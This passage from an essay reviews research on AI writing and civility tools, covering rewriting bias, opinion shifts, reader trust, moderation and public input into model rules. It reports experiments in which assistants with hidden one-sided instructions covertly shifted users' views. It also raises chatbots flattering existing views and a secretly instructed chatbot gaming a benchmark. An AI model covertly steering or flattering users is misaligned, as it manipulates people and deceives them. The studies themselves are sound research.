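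This comparison alone would not prove much, because the pro-life posts may have contained more claims that invited supporting facts, and a true statement can count as taking sides. In one of the examples given to GPT-5.4, a research finding about when a fetus can feel pain is labeled as support for abortion.

The researchers dealt with most of that problem by keeping the posts the same and removing, one at a time, the instructions' four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. Only one guideline significantly increased the bias. It told Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for stating an opinion without caring who disapproves.) Adding this line to the other three widened the gap by 20 points, and without it no significant bias remained.

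The guideline doesn't mention abortion. Whoever wrote it may have had no view on the subject, or may not have realised that Grok would treat the pro-choice position as mainstream. Similarly, telling a coaching tool to "challenge assumptions" or "keep things positive" might favour one side in some debates but not in others. The audit used only 2016 posts on one topic, so it can't show whether the guideline had a similar effect on other subjects.

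X could remove the bias by deleting a sentence, but Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European Union law would require it to. The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk for influencing votes only if they are intended for that purpose. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce risks to public debate, but it is unclear whether a court would count biased AI text as such a risk.

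### The end of LinkedIn's rewriting feature

Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled their editing task partly on LinkedIn's tool for improving posts, which people used for more than two years before the company withdrew it in July 2026. They did not test LinkedIn's system, so their results do not show that its rewrites were biased.

LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, presented the change as part of a campaign against "AI slop", low-quality text that relies too much on AI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. LinkedIn did not give bias as a reason either. The company also introduced a button for reporting such posts. According to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*, LinkedIn privately tells the author that others felt the post may have seemed inauthentic. LinkedIn once offered to polish people's posts, and this tool introduces a new norm, enforced by readers,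 against posts that sound too polished.

Removing the feature may not change much. Entrepreneur had suggested that LinkedIn's AI writing tools were not popular with users, but Pangram's detector classified 40% of long posts on LinkedIn as fully AI-generated, so many people probably bring in text from chatbots elsewhere. LinkedIn does not control those chatbots' instructions, and the audit found similar biases in models from different companies. The replacement proofreader is supposed to preserve the user's voice, which should limit changes of opinion, but the study of AI-edited essays found that even grammar corrections shifted meaning slightly.

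### Whether writers change their own minds

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a writing assistant could influence its users. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for one group and that it is bad for the other. The researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to adopt the writer's view when it conflicted with the instruction.

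People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its position in any given sentence. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant had praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The assistant that criticised social media shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

Laziness explains part of the effect on the posts. Participants who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant most closely, but those who took four to six minutes also moved towards its side. Few participants noticed the assistant's bias, and even among those whose own view it opposed, only 30% said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

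Jakesch and colleagues chose their subject because few people have entrenched views on it. A newer study from the same Cornell University research group, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, used harder cases, such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Its two experiments included more than 2,500 people. Science News reported that people who saw biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position afterward, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who did not.

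People whose opinions shifted even though they ignored the suggested words had still read them, and may have found an argument convincing without wanting to copy its wording. This does not seem to fully explain the shift, because PsyPost reports that suggestions during writing had a stronger effect than the same arguments in a fixed list. An argument may be harder to set aside when it appears while people are working out what to say.

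The researchers warned some people before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the AI was biased, but "their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. People warned beforehand still had to work out which sentences to distrust, and about three-quarters of those who had the AI thought its suggestions were reasonable and balanced. People warned afterwards had already written their essays. A tool that marked each change of position in a draft might work better, but these experiments did not test one.

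Both experiments used assistants that researchers had deliberately made one-sided, so the results show that such an assistant can shift opinions but not whether an ordinary one does. Participants also gave their opinions soon after writing, when they may have wanted to be consistent with what they had written. No study has yet had people use an ordinary rewriting tool for weeks and measured both its edits and their opinions.

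The timing of the AI's help may matter. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea is his. Rewrite suggestions usually come after a person has written something, as when the resident has already typed his complaint about the library and the tool offers a gentler version. That may protect the resident's opinion better than autocomplete would, but the Cornell experiments tested only suggestions that appeared while people were still writing.

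## How senders, readers and moderators judge softened speech

If the resident accepts a gentler version of his library comment, the councillor who reads it will know less about him than she would have from the original, even if it still says what he thinks. A reader may infer from anger that a problem is serious, or that the writer has already asked politely twice, but anger can also make the reader defensive. Whether softening helps the resident depends on how the councillor responds to the politer message, and perhaps on whether she suspects that AI wrote it.

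### Citizens' messages to Chinese officials

Zhang and Nie (2026), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, studied both sides of citizen-government exchanges with 214 civil servants and 220 citizens in mainland China. They took 20 real exchanges from the Local Leaders Message Board, a national website where people write to local officials and receive written replies. There were four each of service requests, policy inquiries, complaints, suggestions and emergencies. They then had GPT-4o rewrite both sides, telling it to soften accusations and emotional language in the citizens' messages while keeping the essential details, and to make the officials' replies clearer, politer and more empathetic.

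Each civil servant rated six messages from citizens, three in their original form and three rewritten by AI, on scales from 1 to 5. Citizens did the same with the officials' replies. The topics shown in each form were chosen at random, and participants did not know that AI had changed anything.

Zhang and Nie predicted that civil servants would find the rewritten messages clearer, easier to answer, politer and more respectful, but also less urgent, and that they would feel less need to reply with empathy. The table compares these predictions with the results for all message types combined.

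| Civil servants' rating | Predicted | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Rise | +0.52 | 0.43 to 0.62 |
| Respect | Rise | +0.39 | 0.30 to 0.48 |
| Clarity | Rise | +0.15 | 0.07 to 0.22 |
| Ease of reply | Rise | +0.13 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Urgency | Fall | −0.07 | −0.17 to 0.03 |
| Empathy needed in reply | Fall | −0.11 | −0.24 to 0.01 |

The data supported the four predicted benefits but neither of the predicted costs. Zhang and Nie suggest that fears of AI flattening people's emotions may be overstated, or may apply only in some contexts. But the lack of a statistically significant drop does not rule one out. The estimated drop in felt need for empathy is nearly as large as the gain in ease of reply, which they count as a benefit, and the interval for the drop only just includes zero.

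For complaints alone, the felt need for empathy fell from 3.50 to 3.24, while politeness rose from 3.73 to 4.30. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the fall, but it reports the same for a rise in citizens' clarity ratings from 3.89 to 3.91, which a sample of this size could not distinguish from chance. Judging from the uncertainty across all messages, the true fall for complaints could be anywhere from zero to about half a point. The measured fall is also based on only four complaints.

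Before any rewriting, civil servants rated emergencies as needing less empathy (3.30) than complaints (3.50). The rating therefore seems to reflect how much soothing the writer needs more than how serious the situation is. Even a real fall in the rating would not necessarily mean that civil servants cared less about the problem. An official who doesn't have to placate anyone might deal with it sooner.

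Zhang and Nie's results don show whether softening made complaints easier to ignore, because the civil servants only rated messages and never had to choose which to answer. An official with time to answer only 50 of 200 messages might choose the clearest, which would favor rewritten complaints, or the angriest, which would favor the originals. If everyone's messages went through the same tool, officials could no longer use anger to decide which to answer. That would hurt people whose anger reflects real urgency, but it might be fairer to people who never write angrily.

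Officials gained from rewriting too. Citizens rated the rewritten replies higher for politeness (by 0.34 points), for making them feel heard (0.24) and for building trust in government (0.27). Some of these gains may have come from content rather than tone, because GPT-4o's instructions allowed it to outline next steps where appropriate. Any increase in trust that came from tone alone occurred without the government doing more about the problem.

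Nearly three-quarters of both groups were under 36, and most had degrees. They also judged messages other people had written, and someone with a grievance of their own might be less pleased with the softened version.

### Warmer replies and suspicious readers

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, used older technology to separate the effect of AI text from the effect of suspecting its use. They had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue in a chat app, and randomly gave some participants access to Google's "smart replies", short ready-made answers that a user can send with one tap. Smart replies made up about 14% of the messages.

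Participants chose how often to use smart replies, so the researchers estimated the effect of use from whether participants had been randomly offered them, which their chat partners could not see. The more smart replies a partner used, the more cooperative the partner seemed and the closer the other person felt to them. But the more a person *believed* their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative and more domineering they rated that partner.

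Only the benefit of actually using smart replies is a causal finding. A curt partner may seem robotic, so dislike could have caused the suspicion that a partner was using smart replies, rather than the reverse. People were also poor at detecting smart replies, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use. In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than conversations without suggestions, so it is unclear how the suggestions improved people's impressions of each other in the first experiment.

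### What happens when the reader knows

In more recent experiments, researchers mostly tell readers that AI was involved. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) adds that this happened whether or not participants already suspected AI use.

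The size of the penalty depends on the kind of message. For *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 people in Japan to rate the supposed writers of various texts, then to rate them again after being told that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of each text. AI had actually written all of them. Opinions of the writer fell further as the stated percentage rose, and trust fell most for writers of thank-you letters and other messages to friends. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology after hearing that AI had contributed 10% of it.

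Participants were more accepting of modest help. When they explained their new ratings, the most common theme was that AI had played an appropriate supporting role, and about two-thirds of those comments concerned texts with a stated AI share below 50%. A tool that only removes an insult may therefore reduce trust in its user less than one that writes the whole message. The experiment may also exaggerate the penalty, because asking people for a second rating right after telling them about AI suggests that their rating should change.

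Most of this research concerns friendly messages, but civility tools mainly deal with hostile ones. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. In the main experiment, 280 people imagined receiving a message from a man called John, who thanked them, apologised, bragged or blamed them. Half saw a label stating that AI had helped with parts of the message. When John apologised, the label lowered his warmth rating from 5.83 to 4.75 on a 7-point scale. When he blamed the reader, the label made no significant difference (4.08 without it and 4.22 with it).

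Khadpe and colleagues conclude that an AI label makes a message weaker evidence of the sender's character, whether the message is kind or unkind. The results for apologies fit this well. The evidence on blame is weaker. Their theory implies that the label should make John seem less cold, but the small rise in his rating could easily be chance. A softened complaint combines blame with courtesy. If the councillor knew that AI had supplied the courtesy, she might give the resident little credit for it. She might also think him less capable, since the label lowered John's competence rating from 4.70 to 4.09 across all four kinds of message.

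When a message has no AI label, readers may not think about AI at all. In November 2024, Zhu and Molnar showed 647 Americans an email from an imaginary sender (*Blissful (A)Ignorance*, 2025). People told nothing about AI rated the sender as highly as people told that a human had written every word, while people told that AI had written the whole email rated the sender far lower. When the researchers said only that either a human or AI could have written the email, ratings fell by about a fifth of that gap, as if readers assumed a 19% chance that it was AI-generated.

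People who received no reminder made no allowance for AI, which is better evidence that readers are naive than the figure Zhu and Molnar give for thinking so. They note that 46% of participants had themselves used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks, but that is a share of people, not of messages. Participants had done so on an average of 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16% of days, so a guess of 19% is not obviously too low.

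Readers may have become more suspicious in the two years since then. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers who were unsure whether a person or a model had written a research summary began looking for robotic phrasing instead of judging the science. In the same experiment, disclosing the use of a language model raised trust. The readers were machine-learning experts, and many favoured disclosure as a professional norm, so they may have taken it as a sign of honesty. The result may not carry over to a neighbourhood forum, which has no such norm yet.

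Undisclosed AI help, however, can increase readers' trust in a writer. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20p for each of four paragraphs about politics and let them send some of it to the writer. The researchers said they would triple whatever a reader sent, and the writer could return part of it, so sending money was a sign of trust. Readers who didn't know about the AI sent 1.56p more to writers with AI help than to writers without it. The gain was 2.49p where AI had most changed readers' impressions of the writer, and 0.58p where it had changed them least. Together with the penalty for disclosure, this gives writers a reason to use AI without disclosing it.

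### Whether people want help with their tone

Surveys that ask people directly whether they want AI to advise on their tone are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which a sample of British writers that matched the census on age, gender and race rated how acceptable it would be for AI to change readers' impressions of them. Seeming clearer averaged 81 out of 100, and seeming more politically extreme averaged 35. The writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing the emotions that readers saw in their writing, which is what softening does. But Röttger and colleagues did not ask about help with an angry message that the writer might later regret.

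Such answers also predict behaviour poorly, since the same writers usually preferred the AI version of their own paragraph. A survey can establish what people object to in principle, but not what they will accept when shown a fluent alternative.

People's attitudes also vary with the recipient. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which users found AI writing tools acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for close relationships. A message to a former spouse about collecting the children is harder to classify than a letter to the council, which is clearly formal.

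Some writers feel that AI help alters their tone more than their ideas. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) tested several ways of using AI to write counterspeech, or replies that challenge hateful posts. Writers with AI assistance felt that the tone was less authentically theirs, but only those who used the AI without guidance felt that the message reflected their thoughts significantly less well than people writing alone did.

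Figures for different groups cover how often people use chatbots for messages, but not their attitudes. In Zhu and Molnar's sample, people with household incomes above $100,000 had used chatbots for messages on an average of 2.8 days in the previous two weeks, compared with 1.9 days for those below $50,000. Younger people also used them more. People with professional or doctoral degrees averaged 3.0 days, twice the average for people without a college degree, but the sample included only 24 people with such degrees. Richer and more educated people may write more emails at work, and the question didn't distinguish softening a message from correcting its spelling. The figures also don't show what speakers of African American English want, although toxicity classifiers are more likely to flag their messages.

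### What moderators look for

Moderators judge softened and unsoftened messages differently than other readers do, because they often know what the writer did before and can watch what happens next. *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model* (Heitmayer, 2026) analyses interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together oversaw 123 communities. Theories of deliberation hold that good discussion requires civility, rationality and equality. The moderators broadly agreed about civility and rationality, but they were willing to sacrifice equality to exclude people who acted in bad faith, by which Heitmayer means repeatedly refusing to repair their breaches of the norms.

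Norm repair is the process of putting right a breach of a norm. A moderator responds with a warning or a temporary ban, and the person who broke the norm either changes course or doesn't. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Assessing the quality of online dialogue* (2024), developed the idea and found that moderators cared less about the breach than about the intention behind it. They used warnings partly to find out what that intention was.

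A tool that scores one message at a time misses how people behave across messages. Suppose two residents post the same insult about the library, and a classifier gives both comments a toxicity score of 0.86. A moderator warns them both. One apologises, edits the comment and goes on arguing for Saturday opening, while the other posts the insult again. By the moderators' standard, the first resident is a valuable member and the second may have to leave, but nothing in their original comments distinguishes them. A third resident asks the same courteous question for the sixth time, after five answers and two requests to stop. A toxicity classifier would probably let all six messages through.

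Pre-posting prompts give people a chance to repair a comment before it hurts anyone. They can also show an acceptable alternative, whereas punishment does not teach people what they should do (Chandrasekharan, 2025, *Mind Your Ps and Qs*). But if both residents accept the suggested rewrite, the moderator sees two polite comments and learns nothing about either person. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a related problem with a Reddit feature that checks drafts against a community's rules. The feature mostly helps people who don't know the rules, and it may help deliberate rule-breakers get around them.

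Chatbots also make it easier to fake an apology. A warning is a useful test of good faith partly because a sincere reply takes some effort, but a chatbot can write a contrite one in seconds. Gilbert (2026) moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert describes keeping communities human as a new job for moderators that is "as grueling as it is fraught". Moderators who suspect that AI wrote an apology have much the same problem as the people who received John's.

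The interviews show how moderators think about their work but don't measure its results. Moderators may remember their patient warnings better than their hasty bans, and the people they excluded might describe the same events differently, as the complaints about moderators in the Reddit chatbot experiment suggest. We would need records of warnings and later behaviour to know how often a warning leads to repair, or whether the discussion improves. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users commonly start trying to clear up even ordinary misunderstandings but often leave them unresolved.

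The definition of bad faith would also cover a resident who refuses every warning because he thinks a rule against angry comments protects the council from deserved criticism. A moderator would have to listen to his reasons to tell him apart from someone who repeats insults for fun.

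## Arguments about who may set the standard

A resident who refuses to reword his comment may object to the rule against insults, or to a software company making rules for his town. These complaints need different answers, because a rule could be fair even if a company imposed it without asking anyone, or unfair even if neighbours voted for it. The first complaint is about what civility fairly demands, which philosophers were arguing about long before language models existed. The second is about legitimacy, which means having the right, and not just the power, to set a rule for others.

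### Owing people reasons, and showing them respect

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), ask how people with opposed moral views can live under the same laws. They argue that anyone who wants to bind others by law owes them reasons they could accept as fellow citizens, even if those reasons don't persuade them. "God told me to close the library" fails this test because it offers no such reason to a neighbour who had no revelation. Someone who argues that Saturday opening costs more than the library can afford meets the test, even if the figures turn out to be wrong. Gutmann and Thompson also want people to acknowledge that an opponent's position can be a moral one, and to look for what the two sides already agree on.

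This idea of reciprocity is stricter than the one in the gun-policy experiment, because someone can grant opponents the right to argue their views and still offer them no reasons. A coaching tool that fits Gutmann and Thompson's theory would ask the resident what he would say to a taxpayer who never uses the library. A grader that checks whether reasons support a claim would also fit. A tool that only replaces "idiots" with a milder word would contribute little.

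Their theory also doesn't require people to stay calm. One of their examples is a 1993 US Senate debate about renewing a patent on an emblem that included a Confederate flag. Carol Moseley Braun, the only Black senator, lost a first vote, then spoke again in open anger, and the Senate reversed itself. Her anger made colleagues consider something they had been about to approve without much thought. If a tool had rewritten her second speech as an expression of concern, she might have lost again.

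In *The Virtue of Civility* (2000), Cheshire Calhoun argues that civility communicates respect, tolerance and consideration. A resident who respects the councillors can still be uncivil if nothing in his message shows it. Showing respect depends on shared conventions, just as a handshake is a greeting only among people who shake hands. For the same reason, Calhoun doesn't think individuals can decide for themselves who has forfeited civil treatment. If everyone could stop being civil to people they considered immoral, civility would disappear from the arguments where it is most needed.

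On this view, a rewrite suggestion can be worthwhile even if it changes only a phrase, as long as it follows the conventions of its readers. Between friends, "Bloody hell, Priya, you're right" already shows respect and doesn't need rewriting. The respect must also be the sender's own. When Roblox automatically replaces a player's swearing, the player hasn't shown respect to anyone, but a writer who reads a suggestion and chooses it has at least endorsed the courtesy.

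### Who has to change their voice

Lynn Sanders's *Against Deliberation* (1997) challenges the assumption that people enter a discussion as equals. Sanders draws on studies of American juries, in which men and people of higher status talked more and were more likely to lead. If the group also prizes moderate, dispassionate argument, it can ignore everyone else on the grounds that they argued badly. Sanders proposes giving more weight to testimony, in which people describe their own experience in their own words without having to look for common ground.

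The comment about Gran's large-print westerns is testimony. A grader might mark it down for lacking a general claim, and an editor might cut the mention of Gran, just as the models that revised essays about self-driving cars removed many of the writers' pronouns. A tool consistent with Sanders's argument could ask a quiet participant what happened when the library closed and leave the answer unchanged. The argument also gives a reason to coach listeners, though almost every tool described so far corrects the speaker. A tool could prompt a councillor to consider whether she has replied to what the resident said or only to how he said it.

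Iris Marion Young's *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (2001) stages an argument between someone who believes in reasoned discussion and an activist who refuses to take part. The activist complains that powerful people have usually settled the important questions before they invite anyone to talk. Suppose a council has cut the library's budget and now asks residents to discuss which day the library should close. A courteous discussion would make the cut look like a joint decision, so the activist pickets instead. Young thinks democracy needs both kinds of citizen and does not try to reconcile them.

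This activist objects to the meeting rather than the moderation, so a better classifier would not satisfy them. Columbia's critics made much the same complaint about Sway. The activist might accept coaching in a forum where residents helped set the agenda, but not a prompt on messages that protest the agenda.

Tone policing means dismissing or discouraging a complaint because of its emotional tone. Hemphill (2018), in *More Specificity, More Attention to Social Context*, argues that calls for civility often silence marginalised people in this way. People who face several kinds of oppression have more to be angry about, so a rule against profanity affects them most. Hemphill would keep rules but wants designers to name the behaviour they are targeting, so that a tool can distinguish an expletive in a threat from one in a response to a threat. A rule against threatening another member could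 allow that distinction, unlike a general toxicity score.

Hemphill's short position paper has no data on how often civility rules silence people. The audits of dialect bias supply some of the missing evidence by showing that classifiers can penalise a group even when its members are not angry. But civility rules can also protect the people Hemphill is worried about. She notes that harassment falls disproportionately on marginalised groups, and a forum that tolerates every insult may also drive them away.

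A tool can reduce this conflict by treating anger at a decision differently from contempt for a person. "You shut the library on the one day working people can use it" is angry and accusing but contains no insults. A coach that removed "You idiots" and left the rest alone would be much harder to accuse of tone policing than one that began the comment with "I'm disappointed". But the distinction has limits, because "None of you has ever had a real job" insults the councillors and may also be the resident's explanation of why they made the decision.

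### A lower bar

Teresa Bejan's *Mere Civility* (2017) looks for a standard that people could meet without liking each other. Bejan compares three responses to the religious quarrels of the seventeenth century. Thomas Hobbes wanted people to keep quiet about the most divisive questions. John Locke came to hope they would argue with real charity. Roger Williams, the founder of the Rhode Island colony, expected people to live alongside neighbours they thought were damned, and to tell those neighbours so.

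Williams debated the Quakers in public for days in 1672, then published an attack on them whose title punned on the names of two of their leaders. But Quakers could live freely in Rhode Island, while Massachusetts had hanged four of them. Bejan takes from Williams the idea of mere civility, the minimum of decent behaviour, however grudging, that keeps people in the same conversation.

Each of the three positions has a rough equivalent in software. A filter that hides hostile comments, such as Naver's, produces something like Hobbes's silence. A tool that rewrites comments to add warmth is meant to produce Locke's charity, or at least its appearance. A tool built on mere civility would allow "You idiots" but intervene against threats, slurs aimed at a member, and hounding someone from thread to thread.

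Bejan's standard resembles the official definition of toxicity, since both depend on whether people will stay in the discussion. The weakness of a low bar is that it harms some people more than others. A councillor can ignore one "You idiots", but if she receives forty a day she may resign, even though each one meets the standard. To detect this problem, a tool would need to count what a person receives as well as what each writer sends.

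None of these theories gives a tool a reason to let a threat through, but they differ on the library comment, which is the kind of message coaching tools mostly handle. No standard for such messages is neutral, so it matters who chooses it.

### Reasons to leave it to a model

The simplest defence of AI coaching is that people can ignore it, and most people who see a Nextdoor reminder do post their comment unchanged. Advice needs less authority than an order, and a friend needs none to say "sleep on it". Unlike a friend, though, a platform also controls whether the comment appears. The defence works only if people can decline the advice without consequences. On Sway, declining brings in a moderator, and the chairs of the ICLR conference could see the advice that reviewers had ignored.

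Another argument is that a model can help people who would otherwise have nobody. Most large classes cannot afford discussion leaders, and most neighbourhood quarrels have no mediator. This is a strong reason to offer help, but it doesn't give the provider a right to choose the standard. The provider may even need to take more care, since people with no alternative are the least able to refuse a tool whose standard they dislike. The best answer is to let a teacher or a residents' group adopt the tool and change its instructions, which costs far less than hiring a facilitator.

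Written instructions also let outsiders see the rule, whereas a human moderator's standard may exist only in the moderator's head. Researchers could trace the bias in Grok's explanations to a single sentence in its instructions because X had published them. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, argues in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that training a model on written principles makes democratic oversight easier. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly presents the company's published rules for its models as a reference point that people can criticise.

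However, that sentence did not mention abortion, so nobody could have found the bias just by reading it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges a similar difficulty with its own rules. One is that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and OpenAI notes that different readings of this would lead to different behaviour. Publishing instructions is useful mainly because it lets people test them, but a company can still refuse to change a rule that fails.

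### Reasons not to

One objection to private power is that a company nobody elected should not decide how millions of people speak to each other. Companies can reply that newspaper editors have always chosen which letters to print and corrected the ones they chose. But newspaper readers know who the editor is, and a town may have more than one paper. When Jigsaw decided to close Perspective, unrelated forums lost the same tool for measuring rudeness at once. A company's power comes less from any single decision than from how many communities depend on its tool.

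A shared model can also impose one standard on communities that need different ones. A bereavement group and a forum for rival football fans should not have the same threshold for mockery. Defenders of AI can fairly say that a language model handles this better than the classifiers it replaces, because it can follow different instructions in each community. That is true if someone in the community writes the instructions and checks how the model applies them. Otherwise, every community gets the standard the model learned in training.

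Defaults matter because people often leave them unchanged, and OpenAI itself calls a model's defaults "powerful". But a comment box without a prompt is also a default, and it favours whoever types fastest and cares least about the reader. Removing the prompt is therefore not neutral, and a more useful comparison is between defaults that are easy to change and those that are not. A tool could let the resident switch reminders off in one step, remember the choice and tell nobody. This would answer most of the objection, but the rudest users would be the first to switch the reminders off.

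The last objection is that deciding whether a situation deserves anger, and how much, is part of being a citizen, and people may get worse at it if they always leave that decision to software. A coach's defenders can reply that good advice teaches, as a teacher's comments on an essay do. Both claims are guesses, because no experiment on these tools has settled which happens. The design probably matters, since a prompt such as "Would you say this to her face?" leaves the judgement to the writer, whereas a writer can accept a finished rewrite with one tap.

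### Rules made by communities and by users

Letting each community write its own rules answers the complaint that a distant company is in charge. Members know the local jokes, can argue about a rule and can see it applied. But moderators often write the rules on the community's behalf, and several participants in the Reddit chatbot experiment distrusted moderators' motives. A majority can also adopt a rule that burdens a minority. If most residents of a town dislike how the people on one estate talk, a rule against "coarse language" could win a fair vote and still be unfair. Such a rule is better judged by whether the people it flags most often had a say in it and can get it changed.

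Letting users choose the standard avoids imposing the majority's norms on them. OurFamilyWizard already lets parents pick a tone, and a general tool could let people write their own instructions, such as "remove insults but keep my anger". This seems right for advice about a person's own wording, but it doesn't work for protecting the reader. A man who enjoys abusing his former wife would choose the most permissive setting, and his choice should not determine what she has to put up with.

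A community could combine the two remedies by setting a short list of things that no member may do to another and leaving style above that minimum to each writer. This would come close to Bejan's mere civility, with more courtesy optional. People would still argue about whether "idiots" belongs on the list, but that dispute would be narrower than one over a model's whole idea of reasonable speech.

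### Asking the public

Most coaching tools run on a few companies' models, so any rules a town sets are added to rules it did not write. Two of those companies have tried asking the public what the rules should be. One of them, Anthropic, trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

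The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything that training on principles could not achieve, which left 275 statements. To choose among these, they sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares:

group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

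Suppose 900 of 1,000 voters belong to group A and 100 to group B, and 90% of A and 20% of B agree with the statement "The AI should soften angry messages". Then 83% of all voters support the statement, but its score is the product of the two groups' rates, 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The statement would fail because the effective threshold for inclusion was 0.723. With two groups, no statement can pass unless at least 72.3% of each group supports it.

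This rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it protects only groups that vote differently from each other. Speakers of a dialect who are spread across both groups get no special weight. The researchers could not make the sample representative by race because the survey company's tools did not allow it, and they excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

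A consensus rule also gives the public the least influence over the questions that divide it most, including some about civility. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should be honest, so the constitution would include that rule. But people disagree about whether a chatbot should soften angry messages, so the constitution would contain neither that rule nor its opposite, and the model's earlier training would determine how it handles such messages.

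Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The public version showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer. Public input did no obvious harm, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, so the results don't show that the public got what it asked for. The effect on Anthropic's products seems to have been small. According to the company's model card for Claude 3 (2024), the exercise led to one new principle, on respect for disability rights.

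OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. They did not read OpenAI's rules, known as the Model Spec. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time.

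That figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If it counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would agree half the time. The ranking model had also been trained on human preference data, as OpenAI points out, so it may have matched people's preferences for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. The disagreements were mostly about the boundaries of speech, such as political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. Coaching tools also work at those boundaries, so the average may overstate how well the rules would match public opinion there.

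OpenAI adopted some of the changes drawn from the results, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on generating political content. OpenAI's staff reasonably weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, practical limits and risks that participants had not been asked to consider, such as large-scale political manipulation. But the company did not take the final proposals back to the participants, and it says public input is less likely to change its highest-ranking rules.

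Both exercises were consultations, since neither company had to accept what the public decided. They gave the companies better information about what people want, and both teams published their data so that others could check the conclusions. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the limitations of its work, partly because people may find it hard to follow a process with so many automated steps. An exercise about civility could be smaller and more binding. Nextdoor, for example, could ask a random sample of a town's residents to choose the threshold for its reminders there, and promise in advance to use their answer.

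### Judging influence by what deliberation does

Outside auditors can check a tool without relying on its maker, but they also need a standard. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose taking it from deliberative polls. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then states its views again. If a chatbot changes people's opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll did, Hewitt and colleagues treat this as initial evidence that its influence is acceptable. This standard is appealing because people who disagree about taxes might still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to change one's mind about them.

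To test the idea, they randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss either policy proposals or, as a control, travel with one of six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The 65 proposals came from four earlier polls. Opinions moved in broadly the same directions as in the polls, both on national issues such as tax and energy (p = 0.02) and on rules for chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such pattern.

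One difference that matters for civility is that the deliberative polls had brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer on a scale from 0 to 10, while the chatbot conversations left the distance between them about the same (+0.03). Opinions overall became slightly more spread out after talking to a chatbot, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter people's existing views more than a human opponent would, but they did not test this. Another possible reason is that meeting a decent person from the other party gives people a reason to soften that a chatbot's arguments do not.

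Hewitt and colleagues call their standard procedural, but their experiment compares outcomes. A manipulative chatbot secretly instructed to push people towards the polls' results would score very well. The researchers warn against training models to match the benchmark, which would create this problem. A match is also weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a model could produce the same result through a worse process, whereas auditors can at least use a large difference to decide where to look.

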